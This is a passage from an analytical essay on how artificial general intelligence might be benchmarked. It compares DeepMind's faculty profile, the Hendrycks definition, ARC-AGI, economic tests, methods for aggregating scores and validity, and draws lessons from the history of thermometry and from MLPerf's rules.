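Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, stay private so that no model can train on them, and pass an independent audit. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles but no total score.

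According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that falls below the median person on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They don't say which of these profiles would amount to AGI.

Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it sounds. Suppose that people's scores follow a bell curve and that any two faculties correlate at 0.5, about the usual figure for human tests. Each person's ten scores then behave like ten random numbers with the same eleventh number subtracted from each, where all eleven are drawn independently from the same bell curve. All ten scores are above the median only if the eleventh number is the smallest, which happens for one person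 in eleven. About 91% of the adults in the sample would therefore fail a test of general intelligence that required an above-median score on every faculty.

Burnell and colleagues think useful benchmarks already exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but they see large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so models may have seen the answers. To fill the gaps, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design tests for the four faculties above or for executive functions.

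The contest produced new tests, but not the measurements that the protocol requires. Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games, won one of the prizes for executive functions. According to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of its two designers, in some of the games the player must either gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku described its decision to build a farm as a critical mistake, then kept building. In other games, the player must find out which creatures beat which, and the answer may reverse mid-battle.

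Five people tried the battle games, and all of them found the games quite trivial. This suggests that the models' failures were odd, but five people are far from a representative sample of adults. The designer also concedes that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work and has not been shown to give stable results when the prompts are reworded.

nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four $25,000 grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The opinion piece is mostly about complaints from readers of the forum Hacker News that an AI system wrote a different winning entry. The readers may be right, but the article offers no evidence beyond their complaints, and an AI-written test could still be good. The more serious shortfall is that new tasks were only the first of the three stages, and five testers can't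 provide the human sample needed to calculate a percentile.

DeepMind has since added a test of reliability, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), with 544 prompts that check whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that a three-week contest offers another $50,000 for simple tasks that leading models still get wrong. The test measures variation between a model's repeated answers, which the earlier protocol treats as measurement noise. This variation matters in practice because a model that answers each of 100 easy questions correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering all of them correctly.

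### Candidates that already exist

Other researchers think the field has had a workable test since 2025. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They break this down into ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each ability counts for 10% of an AGI score, and a system has to reach 100% to qualify.

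GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Each ability was worth ten points. GPT-5 got ten for mathematics, ten for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning about new problems and six for hearing. It got four each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge, three for speed, and zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-4 got zero for memory storage, reasoning, vision and hearing.

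Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website, so the 57% describes a system that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Newer models can be scored, because the definition is a list of tasks that people check by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time. This flexibility protects the definition from saturation and leaked questions, but it also means that two testers could give the same model different scores.

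The two lists of ten abilities differ in ways that would affect a model's results. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three places. In DeepMind's taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues give it one, because the division between short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not apply to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed in their ten, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Social cognition has its own place in DeepMind's list but is mainly a component of reasoning in the other.

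ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The idea comes from the researcher François Chollet, who defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after accounting for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. On this view, a system that has mastered every profession through enormous amounts of practice might be less intelligent than one that can learn any of them in a week.

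The second version, ARC-AGI-2, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out from a few examples how one grid turns into another. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no special training can solve every task, but the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24%. About a year later, on 4 December 2026, the foundation announced a winning score of 91.25%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the top score came from hidden tasks, so the system could not have memorised the answers.

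ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games. They come without instructions, so a player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize (2026) awarded a prize for the contest round that ended on 30 June, it still described the games as hard for AI. On 3 September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the new model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

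The model's score was either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Later results collected by Faisal have the same gap:

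| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in attributing the difference to the software. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter lets the model keep its own earlier reasoning, and a person who forgot everything except some brief notes would also play badly. But only the standard harness tests all the companies' models under the same conditions, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads there, not the model with the perfect score.

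A high score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require breadth. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner scored on the private tasks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on the public tasks with a program that has no neural network. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open language model to reach 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3, and credits many separate engineering choices for the results.

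Chollet's definition of intelligence gives less credit for skill that designers build in or that a system gains from heavy practice. The leaderboard percentages record only how well a system did on the tasks, so anyone who wants to know how efficiently it learned has to find out separately how much skill was built in and how much practice it had.

Economic tests measure generality by the range of work a system can do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GDPval, one of the practical tests in Zhu's battery, similarly uses professional assignments.

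GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because an OpenAI executive presented it as the start of the AGI era. A dash in the table means the model has no published result.

| Test | What counts as general | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | — |
| DeepMind's cognitive profile | Ten faculties, compared with a sample of adults | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | 62.7% or 99.9% |
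| Remote Labor Index | Completing paid freelance projects | About 21% |
| GDPval | Completing professional assignments | — |

The results range from about 21% to 99.9%. The model has no result on the two tests of long-term memory, although GPT-5's most serious weakness was a score of zero for storing memories.

### Definitions that come apart

Researchers first used the term AGI mainly to distinguish general systems from narrow ones that could do one thing, such as play chess or filter spam. The exact definition hardly mattered then, because no system came close to the breadth of human abilities. Anyone who expected AI to progress evenly, from the level of a child to that of a graduate, could also assume that a system would meet all the definitions at about the same time.

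The argument that no single test can work starts from the premise that this assumption is false. If ten abilities improve at the same steady pace but reach the human level at different times, with a standard deviation of one year, the first and last will be about three years apart on average. A system would then meet a definition that requires half of the abilities about a year and a half before it met one that requires all ten. During that period, people using the two definitions could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

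A strong general factor would not prevent this. In the example, the ten abilities rise exactly in step, so their scores correlate perfectly across models from different dates, and the first principal component explains all the variance. Standardising the scores removes information about how far each ability is from the human level. Even perfect correlations between benchmarks are therefore no evidence that the definitions of AGI will coincide.

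Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) compares four prominent definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require AI to match human versatility on ten abilities. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton requires it to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a DeepMind proposal, rates a system separately on how many things it can do and how well it does them. It defines a "competent" AGI as one that performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

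Todd concluded in early 2026 that AI satisfied none of the four. Models could solve scientific and mathematical problems at an expert level, but they were worse than almost anyone at managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, learning from long experience or dealing with people who were trying to cheat them. The list has quickly become dated as models have become able to complete longer tasks. Todd also cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who expects AI's abilities to stay very uneven long after it has begun to transform society. If Toner is right, the most important changes could come from systems that don't meet some definitions of AGI.

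Serious claims that AGI had arrived appeared in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was a decade or more away. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman's claim was about how people may one day see that moment, and that OpenAI did not officially declare it had built AGI. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI", because the public evidence showed a major advance in learning and computer use but not human-level ability across the full range of real life.

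OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, but the evidence from Astra's launch was mostly about other things. An October 2026 article by EconoTimes notes that the ARC scores don't show whether Astra meets this definition, and that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for it. The Remote Labor Index suggests that it does not, since Astra's work was as good as a professional's on only about one project in five. The index covers freelance projects, which are a small part of the economy, so it can't settle the matter, but it is closer to the definition than the ARC games are. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the updated GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on those games in November and that users were complaining about its failures.

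Todd prefers to stop asking about AGI and instead name the ability that matters. The forecasting group AI Futures, for example, has separate milestones for an AI that can replace a leading company's whole programming staff and one that can fully automate AI research. An economist might care more about an AI that can do most remote jobs at the same cost as a skilled person. Each milestone could have its own test, and a system could pass one without passing the others.

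That is good advice for forecasters, but it doesn't make AGI untestable. If each milestone is testable, so is each precisely stated definition of AGI. Because AI abilities are uneven, a system can meet some definitions and fail others, and no single result would then satisfy the people behind all of them. A test could still show whether AI matches a well-educated adult in ten named abilities.

### Whether human abilities are the right list

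Both lists of ten come from the study of people, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that human categories may not fit AI systems. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to AI, and they note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing with lasers and generating images directly. Language models also take in text as a stream of coded symbols without seeing it. Burnell and colleagues therefore treat this in their taxonomy as a kind of perception with no human equivalent, and they suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

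Adding a missing category is easier than dealing with abilities that don't divide in AI as they do in people. Psychologists separate working memory from reasoning because some people are good at one and less good at the other, and because patients can lose one and keep the other. Neither fact is evidence about language models. Ilić and Gignac looked for four human abilities in language models and found that they did not separate. Their battery was narrow, so this is weak evidence that no such division exists, but it is a reason to check before assuming one.

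The objection matters most when a benchmark uses a few tasks to measure a whole faculty. Decades of research link repeating digits to other memory tasks, so a person who can repeat a long list of them probably has a good working memory in general. A language model can copy the list from its prompt, and may do so perfectly but still lose track of its plan in a long project. Turn Bench makes a similar point about work, noting that psychologists have evidence connecting human tests with professional success, while little such evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects a system's performance on real tasks.

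If the question is only whether AI can do what people can do, human abilities are the right list by definition, and it doesn't matter whether a machine uses the same processes. DeepMind's taxonomy describes what a system accomplishes and leaves open how. But the ten faculties are then a checklist, and a good result on one of them shows only that the system can do the tasks in the test and others very like them. The smaller the sample of tasks, the weaker the evidence a human-level score provides about the rest of the faculty. Rating tasks by their demands, as ADeLe does, might avoid some of this difficulty, but ADeLe's scales also start from human categories.

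The economic tests don't need a theory of abilities, because a freelance project that meets a client's standard is useful however the system produced it. But when a system fails, they give less information about why, since a rejected project could reflect poor visual perception, poor planning or a misunderstanding of what the client wanted. Burnell and colleagues therefore regard tests of faculties and tests of real work as complementary.

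### What would remain after every test

If someone built all the proposed tests and ran them on every leading model, with proper human samples, many disputes would end. We would know whether current models still score zero for storing new memories, and whether most adults are better than the models at judging other people's intentions. We would also know whether models that learn ARC-AGI-3's games faster than people are equally quick to learn a new language or a new job. If they were not, there would be much less reason to treat the games as a measure of general learning.

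The results might make the dispute over definitions irrelevant for a while. No one called GPT-2 an AGI, because it failed by every standard, and there would be little to argue about if a system passed every test in the table above. The case against a single test is strongest between these extremes, when systems are well past some of the marks and well short of others, as they are in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has the highest score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness but falls short of professional quality on more than half of the freelance projects.

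There would still be disagreement about which people to compare AI with. Suppose a model reviews contracts better than 95% of adults but better than only 30% of lawyers. It is far above the median of DeepMind's sample of adults with a secondary education, but below the standard in *Levels of AGI*, which compares AI with people who have the relevant skill. Both percentages are correct, and more data would make them more precise without settling which group to use. Todd prefers the comparison with skilled people because employers don't hire at random. Someone who wants to know whether machines have the general intelligence of an ordinary person has an equally good reason to compare them with adults in general.

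A similar question is whether to test AI systems with tools. ARC Prize has run GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses, but people still disagree about which result counts. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies increasingly sell models and tools together and often don't disclose how they work. They admit that this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. In some cases, allowing tools defeats the purpose of the test, since a system that looks up historical dates online is no longer showing what it remembers. A reader of Todd's essay adds that human performance depends on tools too, because a mathematician with good software can do far more than one with a pencil.

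People would also still disagree about whether intelligence lies in what a system can do, how fast it learns or how much of the economy's work it can take over. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they define human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They also exclude physical skills, while DeepMind's list includes control of a body or a robot. A government preparing for unemployment and a psychologist comparing minds could accept every result and still reasonably use "AGI" for different systems.

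Finally, a perfect score might not be enough to show that a system is AGI. Todd suspects that a system could score 100% on the ten abilities and still fall short, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Replacing each test once models have mastered it fits the foundation's stated aim of measuring the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, though critics may call it moving the goalposts. By ARC Prize's definition, AGI will have arrived only when no such gap can be found, so a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be a reason to look for another one.

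## What agreement on an AGI benchmark would require

A test can settle an argument only if both sides accept its terms before they see the result. For AGI, the terms would have to include what happens when a system passes, because designers who answer every pass with a harder test never reach a verdict. People could agree on the terms without sharing a theory of intelligence, just as drivers can accept a driving test without agreeing on what makes the best driver. But they would have to settle at least nine things.

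| Choice | What people would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Concept | Whether general intelligence means broad ability, fast learning or useful work |
| Tasks | Which kinds of task belong in the test, and how designers pick examples of each |
| Human comparison group | Adults in general, well-educated adults or people skilled at each task |
| Test conditions | Tools, time limits, number of attempts, and who may see the questions |
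| Weights and averaging | How much each ability counts, and whether a strength can offset a weakness |
| Pass mark | What level counts as AGI, and how sure testers must be that a system has reached it |
| Evidence of validity | How to show that the tasks measure the abilities they are named after |
| Revision | When to replace tasks, and how to keep old and new results comparable |
| Who decides | Who writes the rules, runs the test and rules on disputes |

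Existing proposals settle only some of these choices. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the concept, the weights, the comparison group and a pass mark of 100%, but let testers supply many of the tasks. DeepMind's protocol specifies a sample of adults and private tasks, but has no total score or pass mark. Two people who adopt the same proposal could therefore still disagree about whether a system is an AGI.

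### Sampling the tasks

Every test is a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain, another 27.0% used some, and only 17.1% drew any tasks at random. Benchmarks that reuse exams are also limited by how those exams were designed. AIME, for example, is a mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on it doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

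The choice of individual tasks matters more than the strong correlations between benchmarks suggest. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), an analysis of 16 AI systems on agentic tasks, the first principal component explained 67.1% of the variance across benchmarks but only 32.0% across single tasks. Averaging over many tasks cancels much of what is peculiar to each one, which a short test can't do. On WideSearch, a web-research benchmark, a few well-chosen tasks gave almost the same ranking of systems as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.99). On CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the correlation was 0.75. The researchers picked those tasks after seeing the full results, so a designer choosing in advance would do worse.

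Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training on them, but then outsiders can't find mistakes in the answer key. An independent audit, which DeepMind's protocol requires, addresses this. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, so the agreement would also need rules about what the company may keep.

Agreement would also require a limit on how many times a company can attempt the benchmark. A system whose true ability is exactly at the pass mark would pass half the time by chance. If a company entered five equally good versions of that system and their results were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one passed.

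### Which people set the standard

Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues included a comparison to people. An average human score alone is not enough to rank a model among people, because the rank also depends on how much people's scores vary. If people average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their scores follow a bell curve, a model that scores 72% beats about 88% of them. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it beats about 66%.

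Some human scores describe a group rather than any one person. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average tester solved roughly two thirds of the puzzles they tried. A large enough panel can make almost any test look easy. If only 30% of people can solve each puzzle, and 20 people try each one, at least two of them will solve about 99% of the puzzles.

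Publishing the full distribution of human scores would avoid both problems. Readers could then compare a system with the median adult, the top tenth or the members of a profession. Designers of a pass/fail test would still have to choose a group. If they required a system to reach the median on every ability at once, most people would fail the test, as the calculation for DeepMind's ten faculties showed. That may be a sensible standard for a machine meant to replace many different people, but it doesn't represent the intelligence of an ordinary person.

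### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Suppose model A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities, and model B scores 65 on all four. Which model is more general depends on how one combines the scores.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Idea of generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by four) | 70 | 65 | A large total amount of ability, wherever it lies |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the fourth root) | 52 | 65 | Balanced ability, with low scores costing more |
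| Minimum (take the lowest score) | 10 | 65 | No serious weakness |

Each rule suits a different kind of user. If the scores are chances of success, the arithmetic mean is the chance of completing a task picked at random from the four kinds, so A is better for someone who faces such a mix of tasks. Someone with a project that needs all four abilities should prefer B. If the four steps are independent, A completes the project 7% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and B 18% of the time, and the geometric mean always ranks models by their chance of completing the whole project. The minimum suits a user who can't predict which ability a job will need and wants a guaranteed level.

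Changing the weights can also reverse the result. Under the arithmetic mean, B overtakes A if the fourth ability's weight rises from 25% to more than 31%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the rules as points on one continuous scale:

combined score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p determines how much strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p approaches −∞. A and B tie when p is about 0.65. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, because a weak memory, for instance, limits reasoning and learning. The proposed measure averages the combined score over all values of p from −1 to 1.

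Fourati applied this to the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58% in this analysis (one point above the published total), its geometric mean is 16%, and its average over the range of p is 24%. The same figures for GPT-4 are 27%, 0% and 7%.

The 16% depends heavily on what Fourati substitutes for a score of zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and one zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%. If its memory score rose from zero to 30%, an improvement Fourati simulates, the geometric mean would rise to about 54%, while the arithmetic mean would rise by three points.

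As further support, Fourati points out that the 24% is close to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores of between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things.

The objection to plain averaging is still a good one when the pass mark is below 100%. With a pass mark of 68, model A would pass under the arithmetic mean despite almost lacking one of the four abilities. The choice of average also affects claims about how close a system is to AGI, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway there. It doesn't affect which systems pass the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, since any of these averages reaches 100 only when every score is 100.

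### Benchmarks as voters

People who can't agree on how to combine scores might try to combine rankings instead. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a set of benchmark tasks to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. This comparison makes a result about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 relevant to benchmarks.

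*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the underlying problem in HELM's results for formal logic questions. It ranks three models by accuracy, speed and brevity.

| Rank | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
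| Worst | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote across these three measures therefore produces a cycle with no winner.

Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every such problem. Suppose a rule ranks three or more models using only their rankings on two or more benchmarks. It can't meet all four of these conditions: it produces a ranking without cycles for every possible set of results; it places one model above another whenever all the benchmarks do; no single benchmark always decides the outcome; and the order of any two models depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two, not on which other models are included.

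Majority voting fails because of cycles. Averaging each model's ranks avoids them but makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. On world history questions, Gordienko and colleagues averaged the ranks of 15 models on the same three measures, and Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not, so GPT-3.5 moved ahead. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

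Comparable numerical scores would avoid the problem, because Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use nothing but how each test ranks the models. Averaging gives each model one number, so the combined ranking can't contain a cycle, and the comparison between two models depends only on their own scores. But averaging makes sense only if ten points on one test are worth as much as ten on another, and seconds, bytes and correct answers have no common unit.

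Standardising the scores doesn't settle how much a gain on one test is worth compared with a gain on another. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on a memory test, B leads A by 8 on a mathematics test, and both tests have a standard deviation of 10. Measured in standard deviations, A is ahead overall, by 1.0 to 0.8. If someone adds very weak models that raise the memory test's standard deviation to 15, A's lead there shrinks to 0.67, and B is ahead overall. Percentiles from a fixed sample of people would be more stable, because new models wouldn't change them, but using them would still require agreement that moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile is worth as much in memory as in mathematics.

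The theorem applies only to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and real benchmarks don't produce every possible set. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works if, for example, the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, the rankings fitted this pattern in all 57 subjects. They also found at least one cycle in 51 subjects, but 23 models give 1,771 possible trios in each subject, and more accurate models are often slower.

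Ability tests that correlate strongly should produce few cycles, because they rank models in mostly the same order. But Zhang and Hardt find a trade-off between diversity and stability: the more the rankings differ from task to task, the more an irrelevant change alters the overall ranking. An AGI benchmark has to be diverse, so its designers can't make it stable by dropping the tests that rank models differently.

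### When the weights matter

Strong correlation also makes the choice of weights less important. Take twelve standardised tests that all correlate with one another at r. Put six in one index and the other six in another, with equal weights. The two indexes have no test in common, but they correlate at

r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ 6).

This comes to 0.96 at the average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found. The table compares it with a milder disagreement, in which one person weights all twelve tests equally and another gives half the weight to a single test.

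| Correlation between tests | Equal weights against half the weight on one test | Six tests against the other six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

Disputes over whether coding should count for 20% or 30% of an index often matter little. The weights matter more when comparing the leading models, whose scores on different tests correlate less. They also matter more for abilities that standard batteries leave out, such as storing new memories, because nobody knows how strongly those correlate with the rest.

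The weights also change how close a system seems to a pass mark, even when abilities correlate strongly. If storing memories counted for 20% of the AGI score instead of 10%, and the weights of the other nine abilities shrank in proportion, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 51%. Weights affect future models too, since developers have more reason to work on the abilities that count most.

### Evidence that a test deserves its name

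Before anyone weights a test of memory or reasoning, they need some reason to believe that it measures that ability. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Zhu cites a figure of 53.4% for benchmarks with evidence of validity, which is generous because it includes benchmarks whose designers only argued that the tasks resembled real use.

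The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses the newest benchmarks and many that companies built. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the pattern is too strong for reviewers' disagreements to explain. Misleading benchmark names also have consequences. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ, the bias test whose results look more like those of reasoning tests, is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

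An agreed AGI test would need to pass checks of convergent and discriminant validity, as well as Zhu's test of prediction. Desai and colleagues point out that psychologists usually check a new test's validity against a test they already trust, but hardly any AI benchmark is trusted that much, so researchers can end up comparing one doubtful test with another.

### How scientists settled on temperature

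Scientists once had the same difficulty with thermometers, as the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instrument makers needed fixed points, or temperatures that were the same everywhere, and some of their proposals were poor, such as the melting point of butter. Even the temperature of boiling water varied. One eighteenth-century thermometer has two boiling marks about eight degrees Fahrenheit apart, one for water that begins to boil and one for water that boils vehemently. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead, which gave steadier readings.

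The degrees between the fixed points were harder to set. Evenly spaced marks on a mercury thermometer are correct only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, and checking that requires a thermometer that is already correct. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by using a weaker test. If a type of thermometer measures temperature, two thermometers of that type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so Regnault preferred air thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tied the scale to a theory of heat only in the 1840s and 1850s, well over a century after the first good thermometers.

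AI researchers could run Regnault's check now. Two teams would each build a test from the same definition of long-term memory, without seeing the other's test, and give both tests to the same models. If a model scored 40% on one and 80% on the other, the definition would be too loose to support a pass mark. The check would be especially useful for the AGI definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it relies on testers to find suitable tasks.

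People used thermometers profitably long before they had a theory of heat, which is also a reason not to wait for a theory of intelligence. But AI testing is harder than measuring temperature in two ways. The natural fixed points for an AGI scale are groups of people, whose abilities vary far more than the temperature of steam. Developers also train their models for tests that matter, whereas publishing the boiling point of water doesn't change how water behaves.

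### Competitors who check one another

The computer industry has dealt with that kind of adversary before. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Chipmakers have an incentive to cheat on these benchmarks, and MLCommons writes the rules expecting them to try.

In the "closed" division of the *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), all participants must use the same models, data and quality targets, so that differences in speed come from the machines. In the "open" division they may change the model, but their results are not directly comparable. Quality targets are needed because a phone can run a model faster by compressing it until its answers get worse. The *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) therefore requires more than 93% of the uncompressed model's accuracy, a level its designers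 chose after consulting academics, companies and users.

MLPerf relies on competitors to enforce its rules. According to *MLPerf HPC* (2021), which describes the version for scientific supercomputers, software first checks each entry for breaches of the rules, and then the participants inspect one another's code and results. They may also rerun their own entries with a competitor's training settings, so nobody wins merely by finding better settings. The *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) provides for open code and for working groups that keep the tests up to date. On its *MLPerf Inference* page, MLCommons promises new results about every six months.

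A benchmark can be revised without replacing all its tests. The round that MLCommons published in April 2026 added multimodal and video models, but *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* reports that the most popular test was still based on Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, with as many as 24 submissions. Keeping old tests alongside new ones lets people compare rounds, much as overlapping benchmarks link generations of models in a capability index.

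Some of this would transfer to AGI tests. A version of the borrowing rule would let every company rerun its model with a rival's harness, which would help show how much of GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score came from the software around it. Closed and open divisions would let testers publish both the standard-harness and adapter results without arguing about which is the real one. Open code would be harder to adopt, because publishing the questions would spoil a test of reasoning or learning, whereas a speed test still works when the task is public.

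The concept behind MLPerf was also much easier to agree on, because everyone knows what it means to finish a job sooner. Even so, its rules still let companies choose what to emphasise. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places in the April round, using different system configurations, models and scenarios. MLPerf lets participants enter only some of its tests, whereas the older processor benchmark SPEC CPU requires results for all of them. An AGI benchmark would need the stricter rule, because results that leave out an ability such as memory can't show that a system is general.

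### Judges appointed by contract

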